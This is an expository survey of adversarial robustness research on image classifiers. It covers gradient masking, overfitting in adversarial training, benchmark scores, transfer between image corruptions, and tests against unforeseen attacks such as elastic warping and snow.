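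Another defence resized and padded each image at random, so a change computed for one version might fail on the next. Its inventors thought an attack covering many random versions would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues built such an attack by averaging the gradient over random versions, and the network's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

The same team's adaptive attacks did not reduce the accuracy of a PGD-trained network below the level originally claimed. The network still classified 47% of the attacked images correctly, so the earlier result was not due to any kind of gradient masking the team knew how to defeat.

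Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masking. A one-step attack may succeed more often than a multi-step one, or an attack built on another network more often than a direct one. Allowing larger pixel changes may not help the attacker. Attacks may even fail with no limit on the changes, when they should always succeed because the attacker could turn any picture uniformly grey. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the absence of these signs doesn't prove a defence is sound, as some researchers had begun to assume, because the signs don't cover every case of masking.

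Most researchers now report results on AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists them as two versions of PGD, FAB, and Square Attack. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can expose some cases of gradient masking. Using a standard set makes scores comparable, but the set can't adapt to an unusual defence as a person can.

### Overfitting within one attack family

PGD training is slow, which gave researchers a reason to return to one-step training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that FGSM training could work if the attack began at a random point within the budget.

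| FGSM training on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the photograph, step of 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD dropping to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. The network is learning to prevent FGSM from finding harmful pixel changes, but those changes still exist. FGSM and PGD belong to the same attack family and share a budget here, so even a test within the family can mislead if it uses only the training attack. Accuracy on unaltered images doesn't reveal the problem either, since it was slightly higher in the worst run than in the best.

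A random start only partly prevents the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that at a budget of 16/255, FGSM training with a random start reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for PGD training. The same paper argues that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, and a single gradient is more accurate over a short distance. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a hidden trigger that the network learns to recognise.

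PGD training has a slower form of overfitting, called robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network for much longer than necessary. Its loss on attacked training photographs kept falling, but its error rate on attacked test photographs rose from a low of 43.2% to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the same error rate rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Training and testing used the same attack, so the failure was that robustness did not carry over to new photographs.

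*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that both kinds of overfitting occur because networks lose features that several classes share. They lose these features gradually in robust overfitting and almost completely in catastrophic overfitting. The features disappear as robustness falls, but this doesn't establish which change causes the other.

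The best simple remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues found that basic PGD training, stopped early, matched nearly all of the newer methods that had been reported to improve on it. They chose the stopping point using the test images, so the 43.2% is slightly optimistic. Of the other remedies they tried, only training with additional unlabelled images could noticeably improve on early stopping, and its results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

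### Current scores

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses 186 entries from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network among them correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of images attacked at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% came from PGD alone, an easier test than AutoAttack, so accuracy under attack has improved by at least 29 points since 2017. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks in this category is newer than 2024.

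ImageNet is harder, and its usual limit on pixel changes is half as large, at 4/255. The 30 networks in that category average 73.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 46.7% under attack. The ten most robust average 77.9% on unaltered images.

Larger networks account for some of the progress, but not all of it. The leading CIFAR-10 network is a WideResNet-94-16, a very deep and wide version of a standard design. Codesota's *robustbench-cifar10-linf* also lists three earlier networks that all use the WideResNet-70-16 design, and their scores rose from 66.11% in 2021 to 70.69% and 71.07% in 2023.

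More training images probably explain part of the rest. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, and an image generator can supply millions more. An older copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query* includes entries that used 10 million and 100 million synthetic images. The entry with 10 million scored 60.27%, slightly above the 59.53% for a method that used extra unlabelled data, but the two networks had different designs. Given Rice and colleagues' results, extra images plausibly help by making it harder for a network to overfit to particular photographs.

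These scores, together with the failure of adaptive attacks on PGD training, are strong evidence, but not proof, that adversarial training shrinks the fooling set within the trained budget. Some methods can prove that no change within a budget will fool a network on a given image, but in 2020 Wong and colleagues judged that these guarantees fell short of the robustness that adversarial training showed in tests. The scores also cover only small changes to individual pixels, so they don't establish resistance to a rotation or a sticker.

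### The cost on ordinary photographs

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at ordinary photographs. Mądry and colleagues' network correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training, which is 790 more errors on the 10,000 test images. But after PGD training, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range can fool the network on about 5,400 images instead of nearly all of them. Although the fooling set shrinks overall, some of the additional errors are new members of it.

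Bunzel measured this loss across the leaderboard. For the 41 CIFAR-10 networks whose exact design also had a known score after ordinary training, the average loss at 8/255 was 7.9 points. For the 30 ImageNet networks, it was 8.5 points. The ImageNet figure may be too low, because some of the ordinary scores come from training recipes that people have since improved.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network has a much smaller gap, but it still misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network. On MNIST, by contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues' training slightly reduced errors on unaltered digits. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues' training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point, but their network gained almost no resistance to multi-step attacks.

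Training also takes longer. When Wong and colleagues applied the same speed improvements to both methods, seven-step PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.69% accuracy under attack, while their best FGSM version took 12 minutes and reached 46.06%. A developer who expects attacks may well accept both drawbacks, but ordinary training is usually better for someone who only wants fewer errors on ordinary photographs.

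## Training on one kind of image noise and testing on another

When an adversarially trained network fails against a new attack, the cause may be the attacker's search for weaknesses as much as the network's training. Random distortions such as grain, blur or fog don't depend on the network, so they give a cleaner test of whether training on one kind of distortion helps with another. In the best-known experiment, networks trained on one kind of noise failed almost completely on another kind that looks much like it. Later work found more transfer, mostly between distortions that affect a network's internal values in similar ways.

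### People and networks on distorted photographs

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with image classifiers on twelve kinds of image change, including blur, low contrast, rotation and random noise. Each photograph showed one of 16 familiar things, such as a bear, a chair or a truck, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Between three and six people took part in each experiment. On each trial, they saw a picture for a fifth of a second, then a patterned mask that cuts short the brain's processing, and then clicked on a category. The team collected 82,880 trials.

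Three classifiers trained on ordinary photographs roughly matched people when only the colours changed. People did better on every other change, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation. The networks' errors were also skewed towards certain answers. When the noise was strong, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time. One possible reason, according to *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), is that networks treat noise as part of the object's surface, while people see it as a layer in front of the picture.

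Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch, each on one distortion. Every network beat the human participants by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. So the design of these networks does not prevent them from recognising objects through heavy noise.

### Two kinds of noise that look alike

The most striking failure involved two kinds of noise. *Uniform noise* adds a random amount between −w and w to every pixel, with all amounts equally likely. *Salt-and-pepper noise* turns a random share of the pixels black or white. Before adding either kind, the researchers converted each picture to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30%. The two results look similar, like grainy photographs.

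A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise, and a network trained on uniform noise was close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise. Training on more kinds of image barely helped. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on eight kinds of image, including one of the two noises, it did well on all eight but got only 11% to 14% right on the noise they had left out. A network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

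The two kinds of noise change pixels differently, which may explain this result. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the cut in contrast leaves every pixel between 0.35 and 0.65. Salt-and-pepper noise at 20% then changes a fifth of the pixels to 0 or 1, where they stand out, and leaves the rest unchanged. A network could learn to ignore the black and white pixels and use the others. Uniform noise with w = 0.35 changes practically every pixel, by 0.175 on average, so a network would have almost no unchanged pixels to use. This is only a guess, since the study didn't examine the networks' internal rules.

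The comparison with humans is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested people on uniform noise but not on salt-and-pepper noise. They judged informally that people would do about equally well on both.

Compared with training on ordinary pictures, training on one distortion slightly improved accuracy on a few others and reduced it on some. Combining uniform noise with a second distortion seemed to help, but those networks trained for twice as long, and longer training on uniform noise alone also helped.

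### Gaussian noise and ImageNet-C

Later experiments mostly used ImageNet-C, which measures resistance to common image damage instead of worst-case attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the test in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital changes such as JPEG compression.

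Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got much better transfer than Geirhos and colleagues had. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary photographs, adding Gaussian noise to half of the pictures. Gaussian noise changes every pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, so most changes are small.

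| Accuracy of ResNet-50 | Ordinary photographs | All of ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without its noise group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| AugMix (many mixed changes) | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

The noise group contains three of the 15 corruptions, so these averages imply that accuracy on noise rose from about 27% to 59%. On blur, weather and digital changes it rose by only 4.8 points. The training included none of these changes, so the smaller gain is still transfer. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely fell.

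Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise. The strongest uniform noise in the earlier study had about the same spread as the best Gaussian noise in the later one, but the earlier study also lowered the contrast of its pictures, which made the noise more than three times as strong relative to the picture. Noise strength probably doesn't fully explain the different results, because Rusak and colleagues also started from a trained network and kept half of the pictures clean. Their average gain of five points over twelve corruptions could also include no gain on some of them.

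Another of their measurements, the amount of noise needed to make a network misclassify a typical picture, fits the idea that the type of noise matters. Training on Gaussian noise raised this amount from 39.0 to 74.8 for Gaussian noise and from 39.1 to 74.9 for uniform noise, which wasn't in the training. Robustness carried over completely from Gaussian to uniform noise, both of which shift every pixel independently. By contrast, in the earlier study, training on salt-and-pepper noise had given no protection against uniform noise.

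### Harder noise in training

Rusak and colleagues also trained a second network to generate whatever random noise confused the classifier most, updating the two networks in turn. They then trained new generators against the finished classifier. These needed three times as much noise to fool it as to fool the classifier trained on Gaussian noise (95.4 against 31.8). Yet accuracy on corruptions other than noise, such as blur and fog, was almost the same, at 47.7% compared with 47.1%. Training with a generator that could make small connected specks did improve accuracy on snow, which the specks resemble.

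Adversarial training did even worse. A ResNet-50 trained against small pixel changes scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, ten points below an ordinarily trained one. Its accuracy fell especially far on fog and low contrast, even though ImageNet-C's fog is random rather than designed to fool a particular network. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich had found that one defence, which attackers later defeated, still helped against common image changes. Training on Gaussian noise helped slightly against attacks. Under an attack with a tiny budget of 0.001, Rusak and colleagues measured 28.1% accuracy after Gaussian noise training and 18.1% after ordinary training, though adversarial training reached 58.5%.

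### Mixing many simple changes

A popular remedy for poor transfer is to use more varied augmentations, which are random changes to training pictures. Variety matters because networks tend to memorise fixed augmentations. *AugMix* (2019) describes a method that draws simple operations at random, applies them in several chains, and blends the results into one picture. Training also penalises the classifier if its outputs differ between versions of the same photograph. In the averages above, AugMix did better than training with Gaussian noise on blur, weather and digital changes, but worse on noise.

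To keep the test fair, AugMix leaves out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as contrast and brightness changes. Rusak and colleagues noted that this may not be enough, because one of the remaining operations, posterising, reduces the number of shades in a picture and makes it look rather like JPEG compression, which is an ImageNet-C corruption. A test corruption can therefore resemble a training operation even when the two have different names.

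### Measuring how close two distortions are

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) set out to measure this kind of overlap in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They first trained classifiers on images made by overlaying several copies of a picture, altered with various simple augmentations, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric changes such as shifting the picture helped a lot, but colour changes didn't help. None of the augmentations was a blur, but overlaid copies of a shifted picture look blurred.

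Their measure uses an ordinary classifier's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its answer. For a change t, such as a particular shift or blur, they calculate how much the list moves on average:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [features of t(x) − features of x]

They then draw many examples from an augmentation method and find the one closest to the corruption's average effect. The distance between the two is the minimal sample distance (MSD):

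MSD = min<sub>a</sub> ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

Here a runs over the sampled augmentations and c over random versions of the corruption.

Suppose the list had only two numbers and a corruption moved them by (3, 1) on average. One method produces movements of (0, 4), (1, 3) and (3, 2). The closest to the corruption is (3, 2), which is 1 away, so the method's MSD is 1. Another method produces (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). Its closest is (1, 1), which is 2 away, so its MSD is 2. The first method counts as closer, even though its average movement is 2.6 away from the corruption and the second method's is 2.0 away.

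Using the closest example makes sense if a network needs only a few relevant training pictures. Mintun and colleagues tested whether a few are enough by training on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which is similar to salt-and-pepper noise. Errors on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of it. A broad set of augmentations can therefore help with many corruptions, even if it includes only a few examples relevant to each.

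To test the measure, they took nine simple operations and trained a separate classifier with each of the 512 possible subsets. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance went with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 would be a perfect match between the two orderings). Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between photographs that the features represent it poorly.

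### New corruptions far from the old ones

If augmentations mainly help with corruptions similar to them, a method that does well on ImageNet-C should lose part of its advantage on corruptions unlike those in that benchmark. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and made a benchmark, ImageNet-C̄, from the ten least similar to ImageNet-C by a related measure that compares average effects. The ten include wavy distortions, checkerboards and bright sparkles. The team adjusted their strength so that an ordinarily trained network made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and settled the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed.

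| Error rate on ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (changes chosen for ordinary accuracy) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Rusak and colleagues' generated noise | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix each reduce error on ImageNet-C by about nine points. On the new corruptions, AugMix reduces error by 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian by only 1.1. DeepAugment alters images by changing the internal values of a network that processes them. Combined with AugMix, it also loses nearly half of its advantage on the new corruptions, but it still performs best of these methods.

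These averages combine very different results for individual corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error rate on one kind of striped noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on dark sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%. Without two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been practically no better than standard augmentation. A developer's conclusion about either method could therefore depend on whether the test included a few particular corruptions.

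The results are much better than those of Geirhos and colleagues, and AugMix in particular seems to have reduced the number of randomly corrupted pictures that fool a classifier. But the reduction is smaller than ImageNet-C scores suggest. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back a set of *dissimilar corruptions* for the final test, as researchers already do with photographs.

### Models trained on very large datasets

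Very large training sets reduce errors without anyone having to choose the right distortions. In the same study, a network trained on a vast collection of web images had an error rate of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the new corruptions, both lower than with any of the augmentation methods. This network was also larger than the ResNet-50 in the table, so the improvement can't all be credited to the data. The web also contains many blurred, snowy and badly compressed photographs, so fewer of the corruptions were probably new to this network.

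Noise and blur tend to destroy fine texture before they destroy the outline, so more recent work has tested whether such models recognise objects by shape, as people do. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tests this with pictures of objects broken into fragments. People were still right half the time when only 35% of the fragments remained, while models were barely above chance. Larger models with more training data did better, and GPT-4o was almost indistinguishable from people. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, describe a comparison of 50 people and 1,038 networks on the same skill.

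A more hopeful result in the 2025 paper is that networks trained to join fragments into contours came to rely on shape more than networks trained specifically to use shape. So training on one visual skill can change how a network handles other pictures, at least when the skill is general.

Pajot (2025), in *Which Neural Networks best model human*, found that the amount of training data mattered most for humanlike perception of shapes and that network design mattered little. But some fairly small models with moderately large datasets came close to human perception, while some larger models with much more data did not.

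A study by Kato, He and colleagues in *iScience* found a gap between people and neural networks that remained across a wide range of network designs and training methods. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report, the researchers compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and some filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but destroyed the overall outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks were consistently worse than people on silhouettes.

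*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports a similar gap for objects whose outline and texture conflict. People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials, and five leading networks did so in 35%. The tasks differed because only the people were told whether to judge shape or texture, but the networks' answers matched either the shape or the texture in only 61% of trials.

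Besides adding more training pictures, it may help to change their order or quality. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026) report that networks became more robust and relied more on shape when their training imitated the development of human vision.

### Similar to people or similar to the model

Mintun and colleagues call their measure "perceptual similarity", but they compute it inside a network, and its results don't always match what people see. ImageNet-C's glass blur looks like a blur to people, but it works by shuffling nearby pixels, and it behaved more like noise for the augmentation methods in the study. Patch Gaussian, which contains no blur, was close to glass blur by this measure and reduced errors on it. Conversely, uniform and salt-and-pepper noise look alike to people, but a network trained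 on one can fail badly on the other.

The measured distance doesn't always predict transfer. Every augmentation method reduced errors on blue sample noise, a new corruption conceptually similar to impulse noise, even though the distance was large. Training on photographs repainted in the style of artworks also lowered errors on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 52.4%, although these images don't resemble any of its corruptions. Closeness in a network's features is therefore a useful predictor of transfer, and a better one than how similar the images look to people, but other factors also matter.

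This gives another possible reason why Qwen3-VL-4B hardly improved on hidden animals after fine-tuning on hidden letters. The two tasks may be far apart in the model's features, even though people solve both by squinting. Nobody appears to have measured that distance for illusions. Measuring it before fine-tuning would show whether a test illusion that looks new to people is also new to the model.

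## Testing adversarially trained models on unseen attacks

The fog and snow in ImageNet-C are random, so they test how well a network handles bad weather but not how well it resists an attacker. A program can instead choose the brightness of each snowflake to fool a particular network. This snow is an unseen attack for a network trained only against small pixel changes, because bright flakes change some pixels a lot and leave most others unchanged.

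In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built several such attacks and tested them on adversarially trained networks. Training against one attack often gave some protection against others, but less than training on those attacks directly. Strong training against one attack could also make a network easier to fool with another. Later results are better, but the best models still misclassify most ImageNet photographs altered by an unseen attack.

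The paper has two main versions. The first, from 2019, introduced a score called UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness). In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper under the same title, with eighteen new attacks, a benchmark called ImageNet-UA and a different score, UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy). UAR compares a network with others trained on the attack, while UA2 is a plain accuracy, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

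### Three ways to measure a pixel change

Even attacks that only change pixel values come in different types, depending on which measure limits the size of the change. The L<sub>∞</sub> measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, and Mądry and colleagues' limit of 8/255 applied to this measure. The L<sub>2</sub> measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between two pictures. The L<sub>1</sub> measure adds up the sizes of all the changes.

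Suppose one attack changes four pixel values by 0.1 each, and another changes a single value by 0.2. Both changes have an L<sub>2</sub> size of 0.2. The first is smaller by the L<sub>∞</sub> measure (0.1 against 0.2) but larger by the L<sub>1</sub> measure (0.4 against 0.2). An L<sub>∞</sub> budget therefore suits faint changes across the whole picture, while an L<sub>1</sub> budget allows large changes to a few pixels.

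### Attacks that warp or cover the picture

The other attacks work through a program that distorts pictures:

x<sub>adv</sub> = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, A is the program, δ is its settings and ε is the budget. In an ordinary pixel attack, A adds δ to the picture. In the newer attacks, δ controls something else, but PGD can still adjust it step by step to raise the network's loss.

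In *elastic warping*, δ contains a small arrow for every pixel. Each pixel in the new picture takes its colour from the place its arrow points to. A blur smooths the arrows so that neighbouring pixels move together, which makes an object bend instead of breaking up. In the *snow* attack, the program scatters flakes over the picture and the attacker adjusts how bright each one is. The *fog* attack uses the diamond-square algorithm, a computer graphics method that draws cloudy patterns by filling in a grid from coarse to fine. The attacker chooses the parameters that control where the fog is thick.

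These budgets have different units. Nobody can say in advance how far a warp has to move pixels to be as strong as a given amount of fog, so accuracy under one attack isn't directly comparable with accuracy under another.

### Scoring a network against one that knows the attack

UAR deals with this by using adversarially trained networks as a reference. For each attack A, Kang and colleagues chose six sizes, ε<sub>1</sub> to ε<sub>6</sub>. They then found the best accuracy that any network trained on attack A reached at each size, which they call ATA. The score of a model M is

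UAR(A, M) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε<sub>1</sub>, M) + … + Acc(A, ε<sub>6</sub>, M)] ÷ [ATA(A, ε<sub>1</sub>) + … + ATA(A, ε<sub>6</sub>)]

where Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack. The table below has the real reference values for elastic warping on ImageNet-100, and an invented network that never trained on it.

| Size of the warp | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network trained on warping | 85.9% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 57.0% | 22.5% |
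| Invented network | 80% | 75% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 2% |

The invented network's accuracies add up to 247 and the reference values to 402.3, so its UAR is 100 × 247 ÷ 402.3, or about 61. The UAR is higher than the network's average accuracy of 41% because the reference networks average only 67%.

The reference matters most at the largest sizes. An accuracy of 20% would nearly match the best trained network's accuracy against the strongest warp, but it would be poor against the strongest fog, where a network trained on fog reached 64.7%.

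OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the first version, explains that a score near 100 means a network does about as well against an attack as if it had trained on it. Even a network that did train on the attack usually scores a little below 100, because it is compared with the best network at each of the six sizes, and no single network is best at all of them.

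The score uses six attack sizes because a narrow range can be misleading. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), a precursor to the paper, describes tests with 32 attacks of five types and concludes that judging transfer requires a wide range of sizes. OpenAI warns that too narrow a range can even reverse the conclusion. For instance, a network may do well against faint warps only because they have little effect, and fail against stronger ones.

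### Where robustness carried over

Two of the training attacks on ImageNet-100 show how different the results can be. Each row of the table is one network, and the sizes are the attack limits used in training.

| Training attack and size | UAR against the training attack | UAR against L<sub>∞</sub> changes |
|---|---|---|
| L<sub>1</sub>, 76,500 | 70 | 50 |
| L<sub>1</sub>, 153,000 | 81 | 54 |
| L<sub>1</sub>, 306,000 | 87 | 59 |
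| Elastic, 2 | 68 | 37 |
| Elastic, 4 | 81 | 36 |
| Elastic, 8 | 91 | 31 |

The L<sub>1</sub> sizes look large because each is the total change across about 150,000 pixel values, which range from 0 to 255. The largest size allows an average change of about 2 per value.

Stronger L<sub>1</sub> training also helped against L<sub>∞</sub> changes, which the networks had never seen, but the score of 59 is well short of what training on L<sub>∞</sub> changes achieves. Stronger elastic training raised the score against warping from 68 to 91 but lowered the score against L<sub>∞</sub> changes from 37 to 31, so a developer who tested only on warps would have picked the network that was easiest to fool with L<sub>∞</sub> changes.

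Transfer between two attacks can also depend on which one the network trains on. OpenAI gives an example in which a network trains on L<sub>∞</sub> changes of increasing size. At first it becomes more robust to both L<sub>∞</sub> and L<sub>1</sub> changes. As the training changes get larger, its robustness to L<sub>1</sub> changes falls while its robustness to L<sub>∞</sub> changes stays about the same. Training on L<sub>1</sub> changes, however, kept helping against L<sub>∞</sub> changes over the sizes in the table.

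Part of the harm probably comes from lower accuracy on unaltered photographs rather than from the second attack itself. Strong adversarial training makes a network misclassify more unaltered photographs, and it will usually misclassify attacked versions of those photographs too. When the training no longer helps against an unfamiliar attack, its only remaining effect is this loss of accuracy.

The scores also form groups. Networks that do well against one of the three pixel measures tend to do well against the others, so testing on L<sub>2</sub> after training on L<sub>∞</sub> adds little information. Fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the picture with wavy stripes, form another group. This one is harder to guess from the pictures, since the three look quite different to people. Warping and fog gave the researchers different information about a network, and both differed from the pixel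 measures.

### Eight unseen attacks in 2023

The 2019 paper found that adversarial training gave limited protection against unforeseen attacks and suggested that researchers might have to move beyond it. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this finding with more attacks and a much wider range of models.

UA2 is a model's average accuracy under eight attacks at medium strength. Two are elastic warping and snow. The others alter a picture's JPEG encoding, lay wood-grain rings or Gabor noise over it, add coloured polygons, make it blocky, or shift its colours within horizontal bars like a faulty screen. Developers may use eleven extra attacks, which now include fog, to tune a defence, but they are not allowed to train it on any of the eight test attacks.

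| Model (all figures are accuracy on ImageNet) | Unaltered | L<sub>∞</sub>, 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Snow | Polygons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L<sub>∞</sub> | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 15.6% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L<sub>2</sub> | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
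| ViT-base, trained on L<sub>∞</sub> | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 42.6% | 14.2% | 46.2% |

The three ResNet-50 rows are the closest to a controlled experiment. Training on L<sub>∞</sub> changes raised accuracy under all eight unseen attacks, although the gain was below one point for polygons and Gabor noise. The average gain across the eight was 8.4 points, compared with 38.9 points for the kind of change used in training. So the ResNet-50 became slightly more robust to attacks outside the trained family, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 21.6 points, much more than the average gain under unseen attacks.

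Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L<sub>2</sub> training as the stronger baseline because it reached 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for L<sub>∞</sub> training. That lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Averaged over the other seven attacks, the L<sub>∞</sub> network scores 10.4% and the L<sub>2</sub> network 10.2%. The JPEG attack may be the least novel of the eight for a network trained on pixel changes, because it also makes small changes all over a picture, though in the compressed file instead of the pixels. In this table, every model with no resistance to L<sub>∞</sub> changes also scores zero on the JPEG attack.

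The choice between L<sub>2</sub> and L<sub>∞</sub> training also looks less important in results on CIFAR-10. With the ordinary training set, L<sub>2</sub> training scored 45.8% and L<sub>∞</sub> training 41.5%. With a version of the dataset about a thousand times larger, made by an image generator, both scored between 51% and 52%.

### The same distortions, random and chosen

Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks without the search, making the snow and other distortions random. This connects their results with those on image noise.

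| ResNet-50 | Random distortions | Distortions chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Trained on L<sub>2</sub> changes | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| Trained on L<sub>∞</sub> changes | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The two augmentation methods do best on random distortions but barely help when an attacker chooses the distortions. The adversarially trained networks do worst on random distortions and best under attack. The right training method for a camera therefore depends on whether it needs to work in snow or withstand an attacker.

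The gap between the columns also shows that harmful distortions are rare but easy to find for an attacker who can compute gradients. In another comparison, a search that tried 1,000 random settings for each picture left accuracy at 74.1%, while a search that followed the gradient cut it to 7.2%.

Attacks are partly specific to the network they target. A small vision transformer classified 78.5% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 60.0% on attacks aimed at a ResNet-50 and to 6.5% on attacks aimed at the transformer itself. A ready-made collection of attacked pictures would therefore make most models look much safer than they are, even if every distortion in it was new to them.

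### Better scores without adversarial training

The 2023 paper also tested models that had not been trained against attacks, and these results were more hopeful. With ordinary training, ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network design, scored 19.2% on the unseen attacks, compared with 1.6% for the older ResNet-50. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that general progress in computer vision has made models somewhat more robust to unforeseen attacks, but not to small pixel changes.

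Model size accounts for some of the variation in scores. In the ConvNeXt-V2 family, the score rose from 9.8% with about 29 million parameters to 14.9% with 89 million and 19.1% with 198 million, though the gains shrink in still larger models. The way a model learns also matters. The first ConvNeXt, which lacks V2's new normalisation layer and pretraining without labels, scored only 10.6% with 198 million parameters.

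Adversarial training still adds to this. A first-generation ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters scored 9.7% after ordinary training, while an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base of the same size scored 22.3%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was 83.8% for the first model and 76.1% for the second, a much smaller drop than for ResNet-50. The training recipes may differ in other ways, so the attacks used in training may not account for the whole gain.

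The two approaches protect against different attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large did better than the adversarially trained ViT-base on elastic warping but much worse on snow and JPEG changes. An average over eight attacks doesn't show this difference, and adding a few more warps or weather effects to the benchmark could change which model scores higher.

DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images, ranked first with 27.7%, but this score needs some caution. Under ordinary PGD, DINOv2 also seemed to resist small pixel changes, with 16.7% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 and 14.4% at 8/255. Quadrupling the budget should help an attacker much more than that, and Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of gradient masking. Two stronger versions of PGD from AutoAttack cut DINOv2's accuracy to 0.0% at every budget. They lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained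 ResNet-50, which kept 33.8% at 4/255, by only about five points.

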